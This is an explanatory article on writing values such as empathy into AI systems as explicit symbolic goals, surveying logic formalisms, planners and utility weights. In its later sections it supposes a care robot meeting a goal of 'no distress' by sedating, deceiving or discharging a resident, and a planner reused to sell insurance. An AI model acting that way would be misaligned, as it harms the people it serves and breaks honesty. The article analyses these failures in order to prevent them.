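# Writing human values such as empathy into AI systems as explicit symbolic goals

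## What does it mean to encode a goal explicitly?

In artificial intelligence (AI), an explicit goal is one that a system stores as a separate, readable statement and uses when reasoning about what to do. For example, a delivery robot might store "the parcel is at number 12" in a list of things to bring about. The neural networks behind today's chatbots mostly don't store goals this way. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and whatever the network tends to aim at is spread across those weights rather than written as a statement.

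The difference matters most when the goal is a human value. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of neural networks, each proposed in 2025 that future machines should have something like empathy built in. If a designer writes such a value down as a statement, an engineer can find, read and check it. But another person or a software fault can also alter it, and a small change may make a helpful machine harmful. Judging this tradeoff requires knowing what kind of machine can store a value as a statement.

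### The parts of a symbolic system

The method comes from symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as statements built from symbols and treats reasoning as applying rules to those statements. Some symbols stand for things, such as `car`, `desk` and `airport`. Others, called predicates, stand for properties, as in `drivable(county)` (one can drive around the county), or relations, as in `at(car, home)` (the car is at home). Both expressions are propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. If somebody drives the car away, `at(car, home)` changes from true to false.

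The system stores the propositions it treats as true in a knowledge base, and inference rules derive new propositions from them. For example, one rule might be that if a place is walkable and two spots lie within it, anyone at the first spot can walk to the second. If the knowledge base also contains the facts that the home is walkable and that the desk and the car are both in it, the rule produces a proposition that nobody entered, that a person at the desk can walk to the car.

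So far the system only accumulates truths. To act, it needs a planner, a procedure that searches for a sequence of actions predicted to make a chosen proposition true. It also needs a goal store, which holds the chosen propositions with their order of priority and their weights. These weights express importance and are unrelated to the weights of a neural network. Since several plans may reach the same goal, and goals may compete, a designer can add an evaluation function, a rule that scores each predicted outcome by how desirable it is.

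### From a stated goal to an action

John McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, used a trip to the airport to explain how a program might get from a statement to a deed. He presented the proposal, which he called the advice taker, at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958. A person sits at a desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The knowledge base holds `at(I, desk)`, the whereabouts of the desk, the car and the airport, and the facts that the home is walkable and the county drivable. The goal is one more line:

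`want(at(I, airport))`

Someone at the desk can walk to the car, and doing so puts them at the car. Someone at the car can drive to the airport, and doing so puts them at the airport. Together, these steps imply that walking to the car and then driving would bring about `at(I, airport)` for someone who starts at the desk. A last rule connects this plan to the goal. Roughly, if the starting condition holds, doing one action and then another would bring about a result, and the store contains `want` applied to that result, then the program should do the first action. The program therefore deduces `do(go(desk, car, walking))`. In McCarthy's design, deducing a command triggers the corresponding action, so the program stops deducing and the walk to the car begins.

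The symbol `want` is a condition in a rule and involves no feeling. Without the goal line, the program still contains a correct account of how to reach the airport, but it doesn't produce a trip from the desk. If `harbour` replaces `airport` in the goal line, the same rules produce a trip to the harbour, provided the knowledge base places the harbour in the same county.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, first developed in 1957, used a method called means-ends analysis. The program compares the present state with the goal, finds a difference, and picks an action that reduces it. If the action is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a subgoal. For example, if a traveller is at a desk and the goal is to be at the airport, the difference is one of place. Driving reduces that difference but requires being at the car, so being at the car becomes a subgoal, which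 walking achieves. The program has this subgoal only because it serves the goal of being at the airport, and the subgoal disappears if somebody deletes that goal.

*Axioms for the airport problem* (1983), a later revision of McCarthy's example, shows how similar goals and beliefs look in such a system. It writes the goal as `want(at(I,airport),s0)` and the belief about the present as `holds(at(I,desk),s0)`, where `s0` is the initial situation. Both have the same inner form, a person at a place, and only the outer predicate marks one as a goal and the other as a belief.

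This goal line does not say how to behave on the way. Any plan that ends at the airport satisfies it, including a reckless drive, and an evaluation function is one place to deal with that. Suppose a designer assigns 10 to arriving on time, 4 to arriving late and −100 to a crash. Driving normally gives an 80 per cent chance of being on time and a 20 per cent chance of being late. Speeding gives a 98 per cent chance of being on time and a 2 per cent chance of a crash. A planner that multiplies each number by its probability and adds the results, which gives what economists call the expected utility, finds:

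- normal driving: 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 4 = 8.8
- speeding: 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8

The system drives normally. If the designer had set the value of a crash to zero, speeding would have scored 9.8 and the system would have chosen it, even though the goal statement would be the same. Predicting how a system will act on an explicit goal therefore requires reading not only the goal but also the evaluation function and the knowledge base the planner uses to make its predictions.

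The airport example is also easier because somebody chose the relevant premises by hand. McCarthy conceded that he could not yet fully explain how a program would collect them for itself.

### Canonical Logical AI

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore (2014) briefly described the general design and named it Canonical Logical AI in order to criticise it. He was challenging well-known scenarios in which a superintelligent machine, told to make people happy, puts them all on a dopamine drip. He argued that these scenarios seem plausible because they assume, without saying so, that every advanced AI will have this architecture. He preferred an architecture in which goals have no single written form. His description is still useful because it specifies what a system needs before its goals can be called readable.

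The design starts from "knowledge atoms", which are symbols that represent things in the world. A logic determines how the atoms combine into propositions. Each proposition can carry a degree of truth, so the system may treat `at(car, home)` as 90 per cent certain. A set of truth-preserving functions replaces the inference rules described above.

Loosemore adds two conditions. First, the atoms may not contain active machinery that makes their combinations behave unpredictably. For example, `at` has to contribute the same thing to `at(I, desk)` as to `at(I, airport)`. Second, the elements of the system must map more or less explicitly and transparently to things in the world, so a thing may not correspond to a cluster of atoms none of which has a clear meaning by itself. Both conditions apply only to the core, so a neural network may still process the camera images and pass its results to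 the core.

Grounding is the connection between a symbol and what it is meant to stand for. The second condition requires grounding but includes little about how to achieve it. That gap may be tolerable for `desk`, but it is much larger for a predicate such as `distressed(x)`, which means that the person x is in distress.

A component that Loosemore calls the motivation and goal management system turns this logical apparatus into an agent. He reports that this component is usually assumed to contain goal statements in the same propositional form as the system's beliefs, machinery for breaking a goal into subgoals, and an expected utility function that scores states of the world. The system then acts to maximize expected utility. He regards the component as an extrapolation from Newell and Simon's means-ends analysis.

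When a system stores its goals and beliefs in the same form, it can check whether it has reached a goal by looking for the matching proposition in its knowledge base. It can also reason about its goals with the rules it already has, and a person who has learned to read its beliefs can read its goals. But software that can rewrite beliefs can also rewrite goals, unless the designer keeps the two separate.

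It is unclear how far anyone ever treated Canonical Logical AI as a blueprint. Loosemore says that writers on AI risk, including Stephen Omohundro, Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, assume this design, but he is arguing against them. He also pointed out that no system of this kind had come close to human-level general intelligence. The most capable AI systems built since then have been neural networks. Canonical Logical AI is best taken as a reference design, the clearest example of a machine whose goals a person could read directly.

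### Four things that people call a goal

People say that AI systems "have" goals, or that engineers "hard-wire" values into them, without distinguishing between several arrangements that differ in where the goal is and what one would have to alter to change it.

The word "explicit" describes the form of a goal, not how firmly the goal is fixed. If the goal store is in ordinary computer memory, anyone with permission to write there can find the line `want(at(I, airport))` and edit it.

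Builders hard-wire a goal when they fix it so that the system's normal operation cannot change it. They can do this without writing the goal down as a statement. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor, gives the example of a cash machine, which checks that the money is available and often limits how much a customer can withdraw in a day. These safeguards are built into the design, so the machine does not need a stated principle about honesty or prudence.

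A goal can be hard-wired without being spelled out. Loosemore quotes a 2008 thought experiment by Yudkowsky in which engineers train a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, then hard-wire an AI to pursue whatever the network classifies as a smile. The goal is fixed, but no sentence in the system defines a smile, and Yudkowsky worried that the network might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a human smile. The example fits rather badly in Loosemore's argument, because a system whose central goal is a trained classifier seems to fail the condition of transparent mapping. Some of the disasters he blames on logical AI could therefore happen without a logical goal.

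A goal can be both explicit and hard-wired. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots have their laws imprinted in their brains, yet they consult those laws before acting. A real designer might store a goal statement in memory where the running system can read it but not change it.

In the third arrangement, developers of a language model may write a document in plain English saying that the model should care about the people it talks to, and then train the network until its answers fit the document. The document is readable, but the trained network produces the behavior, so editing the document changes nothing until the developers train the network again. Instructions that the model receives as text at the start of each conversation are a borderline case. They resemble an explicit goal because they are separate from the network and readable, and editing them can take effect at once. However, the network's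 response to them still depends on its weights, and the mapping from instructions to behavior is far from transparent.

Finally, an observer may infer a goal from behaviour alone. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that treating a complicated system as if it had beliefs and desires often helps us predict what it will do. For example, we explain a word processor by supposing that its goal is to correct our spelling. This explanation predicts well, and Moor stresses that using it does not commit us to the view that the program believes or desires as we do. The program may contain no line stating this goal that a programmer could edit. If its behaviour changes, the observer revises the description.

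A system can have both explicit and implicit goals. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a software framework, then unfinished, that was intended to pursue goals it represents explicitly as well as goals that arise implicitly from its self-organising dynamics. If such a system worked as planned, someone who read every goal stored in it would still not have a complete list of the goals it was pursuing.

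### Writing moral goals down

The idea of giving a machine moral goals in the same form as the line about the airport became famous through the three laws that Asimov gave the robots in his short stories. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. The stories are not evidence about real machines, but the laws resemble a small goal store because they are statements with an order of priority. They also show how a reasonable rule can have unintended consequences. Moor points out that the clause about inaction might oblige a robot to roam the world preventing harm, or lead a robot assistant to interfere with its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk.

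In a 2006 article, Moor gave the wider idea a technical name, the *explicit ethical agent*. Such an agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and resolve conflicts between principles. He distinguished it from machines whose actions merely have ethical consequences, and from *implicit ethical agents*, such as cash machines, which have safeguards built into their design. Above all of these he placed *full ethical agents*, which have consciousness and free will; normal adult humans are the standard example. He recommended that robot ethics aim for explicit agents, which he described in 2007 as still futuristic. In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, the roboticist Alan Winfield thought that researchers were only just beginning to move from implicit to explicit agents, and that this was a much bigger step than the step to implicit agents.

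"Explicit" has a looser meaning in Moor's term "explicit ethical agent" than in "explicit goal". He allowed that a machine might acquire its ethical insight through neural network training or a genetic algorithm, a procedure modelled on evolution. In the 2007 article, an explicit agent need only act as if it had general principles, and the difference between implicit and explicit may be a matter of degree. A network trained to weigh moral considerations well could therefore qualify as an explicit ethical agent without storing any goal statements. A system can also have an explicit goal without having any ethics, as McCarthy's traveller does.

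In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ways of choosing goals for a very capable AI. The most straightforward was *direct specification*, which means working out what we value and coding it into the machine, either as rules, such as Asimov's laws, or as a quantity to maximise. Bostrom thought both steps were hard. He contrasted this approach with *indirect normativity*, in which the designers specify a process for finding out what we value and the machine carries it out.

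That contrast is about who decides the content of the goal, which is a separate choice from how the goal is stored. The instruction "find out what people would want on reflection, and do that" could be one line in a goal store, as explicit and as easy to edit as a rule against injury.

A designer who wants to specify empathy directly has to decide what the statement should contain, even though distress and care are much harder to define than a place on a map. The designer also has to work out what could change the goal, or change its effect while the wording stays the same, and how to protect it.

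## How could empathy be written as a proposition?

Empathy involves several abilities, so a designer can't just add the line `want(empathy)` to a goal store. Suppose a robot works in a care home, and a resident called Ann is crying because her daughter has cancelled a visit. The robot has to recognise that Ann is distressed. It also has to understand the cause as Ann sees it, because a cancellation that means little to the staff may have taken away her only expected visit this month. It then has to give her wellbeing some weight when it compares possible actions, and act.

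Researchers divide empathy in similar ways. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, separate cognitive empathy, the ability to estimate how someone else is doing, from motivational empathy, the drive to care about that person's welfare and help. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, add affective empathy, resonance with another's emotional state, but leave it out of their model.

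### Understanding without concern

A fraudster can recognise that someone is lonely, understand why, and use that knowledge to pick a victim. Software can also model a person's feelings without giving any weight to their welfare. Albarracin and colleagues tested this with agents that played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

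Some agents learned their partner's habits and predicted its next move, but gave no value to the partner's points. When two of these agents played 100 rounds, they both defected in 96 per cent of rounds and almost never both cooperated. When the researchers kept the prediction method but gave the partner's points a weight of 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds. Both percentages are averages over 25 runs.

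It isn't surprising that prediction alone failed, because these agents looked only one round ahead, and in a single round a selfish player does better by defecting whatever the partner does. An agent that looks further ahead may cooperate out of prudence. In another test, an agent with a weight of 0.3 played a partner that copied its last move. It cooperated 47 per cent of the time when it planned one round ahead and 95 per cent when it planned two. Kind behaviour towards someone who can retaliate is therefore weak evidence of concern, which matters in a care home because residents often can't retaliate.

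Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, warn of the same kind of risk in chatbots: "weaponized empathy", in which a conversational agent knows a user's values but does not serve the user's welfare. They had 20 people text a chatbot for a month and then judge, in a two-hour interview, how well the AI had picked up their values. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values, although its predictions matched their questionnaire answers only moderately.

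An explicit goal of empathy therefore has to include concern as well as understanding. The main ways of writing such a goal differ in where they put the concern.

### Pity as a logical formula

Adam, Herzig and Longin (2009), in *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions*, wrote pity and gladness for others as formulas. The OCC theory, named after the psychologists Ortony, Clore and Collins, sorts emotions into 22 types according to what sets them off. In a slightly simplified notation, `Bel(i, φ)` means that agent i believes the proposition φ, and `Des(i, φ)` means that φ is desirable for i. Distress is then a combination of the two:

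`Distress(i, φ) = Bel(i, φ) and Des(i, not φ)`

In words, i is distressed about φ if i believes φ is true and would want it to be false. Being sorry for another agent, j, takes three clauses:

`SorryFor(i, j, φ) = Bel(i, φ) and Bel(i, Des(j, not φ)) and Des(i, not Bel(j, φ))`

This reads: i believes φ, i believes that j would want φ to be false, and i would want j not to believe φ. For example, the robot believes that the visit is off, believes that Ann wanted it to go ahead, and would prefer her not to have this news. Being happy for someone has the matching form:

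`HappyFor(i, j, φ) = Bel(i, φ) and Bel(i, Des(j, φ)) and Des(i, Bel(j, φ))`

Here i believes φ, believes that j wants it, and wants j to learn of it. Deleting the `not` before `Bel(j, φ)` in the formula for pity gives the definition of gloating. The pitying agent and the gloating agent hold the same beliefs about Ann and differ only in what they want.

That desire comes from extra premises. If Fred likes Mary, the designer adds a rule that whenever Fred believes Mary would like to win some money, he wants her to learn that she has won it. Without this rule or some other source of goodwill, Fred can understand Mary's wishes and still not be happy for her.

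The wording of the desire matters if a designer turns the definition into a goal. Adam and colleagues use j's belief to represent the event as happening to j, which works when the task is to decide whether pity arises. But a planner given the goal of making `Bel(Ann, visitCancelled)` false might hide the daughter's message. The designer would need to replace that clause with a desire about the event itself, such as a desire that Ann have company this afternoon.

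The definition also allows i to be sorry for j even if j will never hear the bad news. Adam and colleagues kept this feature because OCC theory has it, but they offer an optional clause requiring i to think it probable that j will learn of φ. With that clause, they prove that if i is sorry for j, i also thinks it probable that j will be distressed at some point.

A further problem is that OCC theory takes account of whether people deserve what happens to them. A robot that copied this feature might fail to pity a resident who fell after ignoring advice. *EEGS* (2020), a computer model of emotion, makes the issue easy to see because it calculates the strength of pity as a sum:

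`sorry_for = desirability × its weight + deservingness × its weight`

A designer could set the weight on deservingness to zero. *A Probabilistic Formalization of the Appraisal for the OCC Event-Based Emotions* (Gluz and Jaques) instead uses a probabilistic logic to check whether such variables have reached a threshold.

Adam and colleagues support their formulas with theorems and with examples from the original psychology book, not with experiments. Their logic also covers only how an emotion arises, so a robot that satisfies `SorryFor` still needs something to turn pity into action.

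### Planning from another person's point of view

Shvo and McIlraith (2019), in *Towards Empathetic Planning*, begin with the action. Their example is Alice, who has panic disorder and agoraphobia and walks to work because she can't face a crowded bus. Her virtual assistant knows of a second bus that is nearly empty, but Alice believes that it is always crowded. The assistant's knowledge base should therefore contain:

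`Bel(assistant, not crowded(bus2)) and Bel(assistant, Bel(Alice, crowded(bus2)))`

The assistant believes that the second bus is not crowded and that Alice believes it is. Alice's goal is `at(Alice, work)`. The paper's printed encoding attaches the `not` to Alice's belief instead, which reverses who thinks the bus is crowded and shows how easily a designer can misplace a `not`.

The method depends on an operation called projection, in which the program takes every statement of the form "Alice believes ψ" and treats ψ as true. This gives it a temporary picture of the world as Alice sees it. The best plan in that picture is to walk, while the second bus is better in the assistant's own picture. But Alice won't board a bus she believes is crowded, so the assistant needs a plan in which it first tells her the bus is nearly empty and she then takes it.

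Shvo and McIlraith also define an assistant as understanding Alice well enough for a given task if the best plans it finds by reasoning as Alice are the same as the best plans she would find for herself. Its advice should then be at least as good, by her standards, as what she would have done alone. Plan cost represents her preferences, with a lower cost meaning that she likes the plan better.

To test the idea, they recruited 40 people online to read 12 short scenarios about Alice and an assistant. Nine scenarios used the empathetic planner, and three used what the researchers called a sympathetic assistant, which assumed that Alice saw the world as it did and so recommended the crowded bus. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how well the assistant took Alice's perspective. The empathetic planner averaged 4.21 and the sympathetic assistant 1.72. For the empathetic scenarios, 82 per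 cent of participants also agreed that they would find the assistant helpful in Alice's place.

The difference is large, but the comparison favoured the planner. The sympathetic assistant was designed to ignore Alice's view of the world, while the planner had complete and correct information, including about her beliefs. The participants judged written suggestions to a fictional person, so the study shows that people recognise perspective-taking when they read it, but not whether such a planner would help anyone in practice.

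This encoding expresses concern for Alice through the choice of goal. The planner helps her because somebody gave it her goal. Shvo and McIlraith say in prose that an assistive agent should be benevolent and should not manipulate people, but they don't build these requirements into the planning formulas. If someone replaced `at(Alice, work)` with `bought(Alice, insurance)`, the same model of her fears could help the planner sell her a policy.

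### A weight on someone else's good

A weighted sum puts the concern into a number:

`U = (1 − w) × own + w × other`

The value of an action is U = (1 − w)S + wO, where S is its value to the system and O is its value to the other person. The weight w ranges from 0, where the system is entirely selfish, to 1, where only the value to the other person counts. Albarracin and colleagues use this formula with the signs reversed, because their agents minimise a loss.

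Now suppose that the care robot can comfort Ann or go and recharge its battery. Comforting her scores −1 for the robot, since it uses power, and +4 for her. Recharging scores +2 for the robot and −3 for Ann, who is left alone. The sums are:

- comforting: (1 − w) × (−1) + w × 4 = 5w − 1
- recharging: (1 − w) × 2 + w × (−3) = 2 − 5w

They are equal when 10w = 3, so the choice switches at w = 0.3.

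| Action | Own | Other | U at w = 0.2 | U at w = 0.3 | U at w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort Ann | −1 | +4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Recharge | +2 | −3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The switching point of 0.3 depends on the scales of the scores. If the designer doubles both of the robot's own scores, the switching point rises to 6/13, or about 0.46, and a robot with a weight of 0.4 leaves Ann and recharges. Someone who reads only `w = 0.4` in the evaluation function therefore can't tell how caring the robot is.

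The same arithmetic explains the Prisoner's Dilemma results. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − w), so cooperating is better when w is above 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperating is better when w is above 0.2. In the simulations, when two agents had the same weight, both cooperated in 53 per cent of rounds at w = 0.4, 83 per cent at 0.5 and 99 per cent at 0.7. Cooperation rose gradually because the agents chose with some randomness.

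A fixed weight also makes an agent easy to exploit. When Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent whose weight was 0.6 with a selfish one, the caring agent kept cooperating while its partner defected, and fell behind by 4.99 points a round out of a possible 5. Better prediction didn't help, because nothing in the design lowered the weight when the partner took advantage.

The formula also requires a number for the other's good, which somebody has to supply. Mohamed and colleagues studied agents that learn by trial and error from rewards and can't see each other's rewards. Each agent learned a model to predict its own reward, then applied it to what it saw happening to the others, in effect estimating what it would have gained in their place.

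They tried the method in three games. In one, some agents must pull a lever, at a loss to themselves, so that others can leave a room. In another, agents must clean a river, without reward, so that apples grow. In the last, they must leave apples on the trees so that the supply recovers. The best agents using the method did better than selfish learners in all three games, and in the lever and river games they matched agents that could see everyone's true rewards. In the orchard game, the agents that could see the true rewards produced more, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent.

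The method relies on others being like oneself. In the main experiments, every agent earned rewards in the same way, so one agent could guess accurately about another. A care robot whose own score rises when it charges its battery has little basis for guessing how a cancelled visit affects Ann. It would resemble Shvo and McIlraith's sympathetic assistant, which assumed that Alice saw things as it did. *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) instead simulated an agent that tried to reconstruct a second agent's values. The second agent earned almost as much as when the first had direct access to those values.

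With several people to care for, the designer also has to decide how to combine their scores. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), which used a similar weighted average, set aside the problem of empathising with more than one agent. A plain average can hide serious harm. If an action gives nine residents +1 each and costs Ann 8, the average is still +0.1. Mohamed and colleagues found that their most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing. One of the alternatives they tested, inequity aversion, subtracts a penalty when an agent is ahead of others or behind them:

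`social term = −(α × average shortfall) − (β × average lead)`

The agent loses α points for each point it is behind the others on average, and β points for each point it is ahead. The penalty for being ahead can make an agent share the cleaning, but the penalty for being behind can give it a reason to punish those who take more, which a care home would not want.

A designer can apply similar weights to side effects. *Be Considerate* (2021) uses "caring" coefficients to make an agent consider how its actions will affect others who act after it has finished. A robot with such a coefficient might avoid leaving its charging cable across Ann's doorway, even though the cable doesn't affect the robot's own task.

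### Duties and prohibitions

A designer can also write concern as a duty. Adam and colleagues include an operator for norms, and one of their examples is close to the care robot's task:

`Ideal(helpSomebodyInDistress)`

Empathy could be written as the proposition "ideally, one helps somebody in distress". A prohibition puts `not` inside the `Ideal` operator, as in `Ideal(not (drunk and driving))`. The operator covers laws as well as moral and social rules. An agent may recognise a norm that conflicts with its desires. For example, a child can know that one ought to go to school and still not want to go.

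A duty therefore needs a further rule before it affects behaviour. Adam and colleagues use norms to define pride, shame, admiration and reproach, but don't turn those norms into plans. The robot logic described in *Une architecture cognitive et affective orientée interaction* (2018) likewise has separate operators for what would ideally be true and for the robot's goals. One simple way to connect the two is for the planner to discard every plan that breaks a duty before scoring the rest.

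The care robot would then comfort Ann even at w = 0.2, where the weighted sum favours recharging. But if there is always a distressed resident, it will keep comforting people until its battery is empty, and then it can't help anyone. The duty needs an exception for low power, and the designer has to choose the battery level at which it applies.

Duties can also conflict. Suppose Ann and another resident, Ben, need the robot at the same time in different rooms. In the logic that Adam and colleagues use, if comforting Ann and comforting Ben are each ideal, then doing both is ideal. If the system also includes the statement that doing both is impossible, it contains a contradiction, because the logic requires ideals to be consistent. The designer can avoid this by ranking the duties, as Asimov did with his laws, or by writing a weaker duty, such as making sure that somebody attends to each resident.

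### Needs that rise and fall

Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, store concern as a set of numeric needs. Their design for conversational agents builds on OpenPsi, an earlier model of motivation. It includes needs for competence, for reducing uncertainty, for staying within legitimate bounds, for affiliation (keeping up a social bond) and for nurturing (giving care). Each need has a target, and the gap produces an urge:

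`urge = importance × f(target − current level)`

The urge equals the importance of the need multiplied by a function of the gap between its target and current levels. The function can rise steeply, so that a small gap has little effect and a large one becomes pressing. The agent tries to keep each need within an acceptable range, much as a body regulates its temperature. Aiming for a range is meant to prevent the agent from pursuing care without limit.

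In a worked example, Mikeda and Goertzel describe a meditation guide whose student arrives in distress. When the system detects signs of distress, the gap in nurturing grows, and the design gives this state the readable label "concern". The system then lists possible actions, including empathising, guiding the student's breathing and staying silent. A fast process favours empathising. A slower process, which compares the actions against all the goals, favours empathising and then guiding the breathing, and the system chooses that. Afterwards it compares the result with its prediction and adjusts its habits. Mikeda and Goertzel say the system is not complete, and they report no tests.

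The slower process gives each action a score:

`score = sum over goals of: weight × average of reasons for × (1 − each objection)`

For each goal, the system takes the geometric mean of the strengths of the reasons in favour, which falls sharply if any one reason is weak. It multiplies this mean by one minus the strength of each objection, then by the goal's weight, and adds up the results for all the goals. For example, two reasons of 0.9 and 0.4 give a mean of 0.6. An objection of 0.5 reduces this to 0.3, and an objection of 1 reduces it to zero.

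Mikeda and Goertzel say that strong objections have "veto-like force", but as written, an objection cancels only its own goal's part of the score. Suppose that sedating a distressed person scores 0.9 for nurturing and, because of a total objection, zero for legitimacy. Talking to the person scores 0.5 for nurturing and 0.3 for legitimacy. If both goals have a weight of 1, sedation scores higher, 0.9 to 0.8. To create a real veto, the designer has to enter the same objection under every goal.

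The needs in this design also belong to the agent. A companion robot with a strong need for affiliation might satisfy that need better if Ann relied on it instead of phoning her daughter. The designer would have to make sure that the nurturing level depends on how Ann is doing, and that affiliation can't outweigh it.

### What "no person is distressed" leaves out

The most obvious way to write the care robot's goal is as a single sentence about everyone:

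`want(for every x: if person(x), then not distressed(x))`

This means that the robot wants it to be true that, for every person, that person is not distressed. The simplest logics of emotion cannot express "for every." *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) set aside a propositional version of the OCC emotions as not expressive enough for its purposes and required a logic that can make statements about all or some things.

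The robot could make this sentence true by sedating Ann. If it measures her good only by the absence of distress, giving her good more weight makes matters worse. Suppose sedation scores 0 for the robot and +4 for Ann. Its value is 4w, which beats comforting her at every weight below 1 and recharging at every weight above 2/9, or about 0.22. A robot that gave Ann's good too little weight to comfort her might therefore still sedate her.

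Defining distress as a belief combined with a desire allows other ways to satisfy the goal. Ann stops being distressed about the visit if her daughter comes after all. She also stops if the robot deceives her into believing that her daughter is coming, or persuades her that she never wanted the visit.

The goal also holds for Ann if `person(Ann)` is false, however much she is crying, because in standard logic an "if... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. For example, if the knowledge base counts only current residents as persons, the robot could meet its goal by discharging her.

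The designer can add conditions that every plan must satisfy:

- `if person(x) and does(robot, a) and reducesAwareness(a, x), then consents(x, a)`: the robot does nothing that reduces a person's awareness unless that person consents.
- `if tells(robot, x, φ), then Bel(robot, φ)`: the robot tells people only what it believes.
- `if person(x, s), then person(x, t) for every later situation t`: anyone who counts as a person now will still count as one later.
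- `if human(x, s), then person(x, s)`: every human being counts as a person in every situation.

The condition on awareness blocks sedation without consent, but it needs an exception for a resident who can't consent and whose doctor has prescribed a sedative. Since a dead person isn't distressed either, the designer also needs a ban on killing that applies even with consent. The rule about later situations prevents the robot from removing Ann from the class of persons, but it doesn't protect a visitor the system never included. The rule about human beings therefore has to cover newcomers, and it works only if the system applies `human` to the right beings, which is a question of grounding.

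These conditions should rule plans out before scoring. If the designer makes them penalties in the evaluation function, a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh them. The list is also incomplete. It doesn't stop the robot from talking Ann out of caring about her daughter, and a designer who adds a rule against that may have missed something else.

Another approach is to change what the goal is about:

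`want(for every x and φ: if person(x) and distressed(x, φ), then offersHelp(robot, x, φ))`

In words, the robot's goal is to offer every distressed person help with whatever is distressing them. Sedating Ann is no longer an easy solution, because the goal concerns the cause of her distress and what the robot does about it. But the robot could satisfy this goal with useless offers. A designer would probably want to combine it with some measure of how Ann is doing, and would still need the conditions on permissible plans.

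### Does empathy require feeling?

One objection is that none of these formulas describes empathy, because a machine that follows them feels nothing. The philosopher Paul Thagard raised a version of it in 2025, in reply to Hinton's proposal. Common definitions of empathy partly support the objection. Shvo and McIlraith, for example, define empathy as the ability to understand and share another's thoughts and feelings, but their planner handles only the understanding.

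The usual reply is that a designer can specify behaviour without settling whether the system feels anything. Mikeda and Goertzel call their interest "architectural rather than metaphysical". In their design, "concern" means a particular pattern of needs and settings, which matters because it changes what the agent does next. Albarracin and colleagues likewise use "empathy" only for the weight an agent gives to another's outcomes. Their agents sustained cooperation without any model of shared emotion, although only in a game with two possible moves.

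This reply is convincing about the goal store. A robot can notice that Ann is upset, find out why and sit with her, and an engineer can write down the conditions under which it should do so. People sometimes help in this way too, as when a nurse at the end of a long shift feels very little but still looks after a patient well. If the disagreement is only about whether to call the robot's behaviour empathy, it doesn't affect the design.

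But feeling may also help people decide how to act. Adam and colleagues cite research in which people who had lost the capacity to feel emotions, for example through brain damage, could not make rational decisions. If feeling helps people notice what matters in a situation that no rule covers, a designer who leaves it out has to provide a substitute. The sedation example suggests that this could be hard, because most nurses who felt sorry for Ann would know without a rule that drugging her was no answer to a cancelled visit.

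## What makes the symbol mean empathy?

The rule that every human being counts as a person protects Ann only if the care robot applies `human` to her. The same is true of `distressed`, `consents` and every other predicate in its goals. An engineer who reads these words supplies their English meanings without noticing. The robot's planner only matches symbols against other symbols, so something else has to connect those symbols to actual people and their situations.

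The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned in a 1976 article, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity", that researchers were making their programs look cleverer than they were by giving parts of them names such as `UNDERSTAND` and `GOAL`. He called such names wishful mnemonics. According to *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he advised researchers to rename a program's main loop `G0034` and then see whether they could convince anyone that it did part of what the old name implied.

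*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, includes one of McDermott's examples, a semantic network, which stores knowledge as concepts joined by labelled links. An `IS-A` link runs from `HAPPINESS` to `STATE-OF-MIND`. Renaming `STATE-OF-MIND` to `G1073` produces `IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073)`, which McDermott said "looks much more dubious". `IS-A` is a hopeful name too, and he spent three pages on its misuse, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's.

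The goal `want(empathy)` does badly on this test. It becomes `want(G0034)`, which is useless to a planner because no rule connects `G0034` with any action. The longer goal of offering help to every distressed person becomes:

`want(for every x and φ: if G0031(x) and G0034(x, φ), then G0040(robot, x, φ))`

If an engineer makes the same replacements throughout the system, the robot behaves exactly as it did before and is no better or worse at noticing distress. Whatever `distressed` means for the robot must therefore come from the symbol's connections. By this standard, `want` has a fair amount of meaning, because a rule links it to action. In McCarthy's airport example, the traveller would still set off if `want` were renamed `G0012`.

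### How a symbol gets its meaning

A definition connects a symbol with other symbols. Adam and colleagues defined distress as believing something and wanting it to be false. Without the English names, that becomes:

`G0034(x, φ) = G0035(x, φ) and G0036(x, not φ)`

The robot can now deduce `G0034` whenever it has the two parts, but it still has to find out what Ann believes and wants. Someone who knows no Hungarian has the same problem with a dictionary that defines Hungarian words in Hungarian. They can look up every word and still not learn what any of them means.

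Inference links add more structure. The robot might have rules that people who miss a visit they wanted are often distressed, that distressed people often cry, and that company usually helps. With enough rules like these, a reader could work out that `G0034` probably stands for distress rather than hunger. But the same structure can fit more than one thing. A thermostat set to 20 degrees that reads 17 has something like a belief that the room is cold and a desire that it not be, so on a loose reading it satisfies the definition of distress. A designer can add rules that exclude thermostats, but it is hard to know whether other unintended matches remain.

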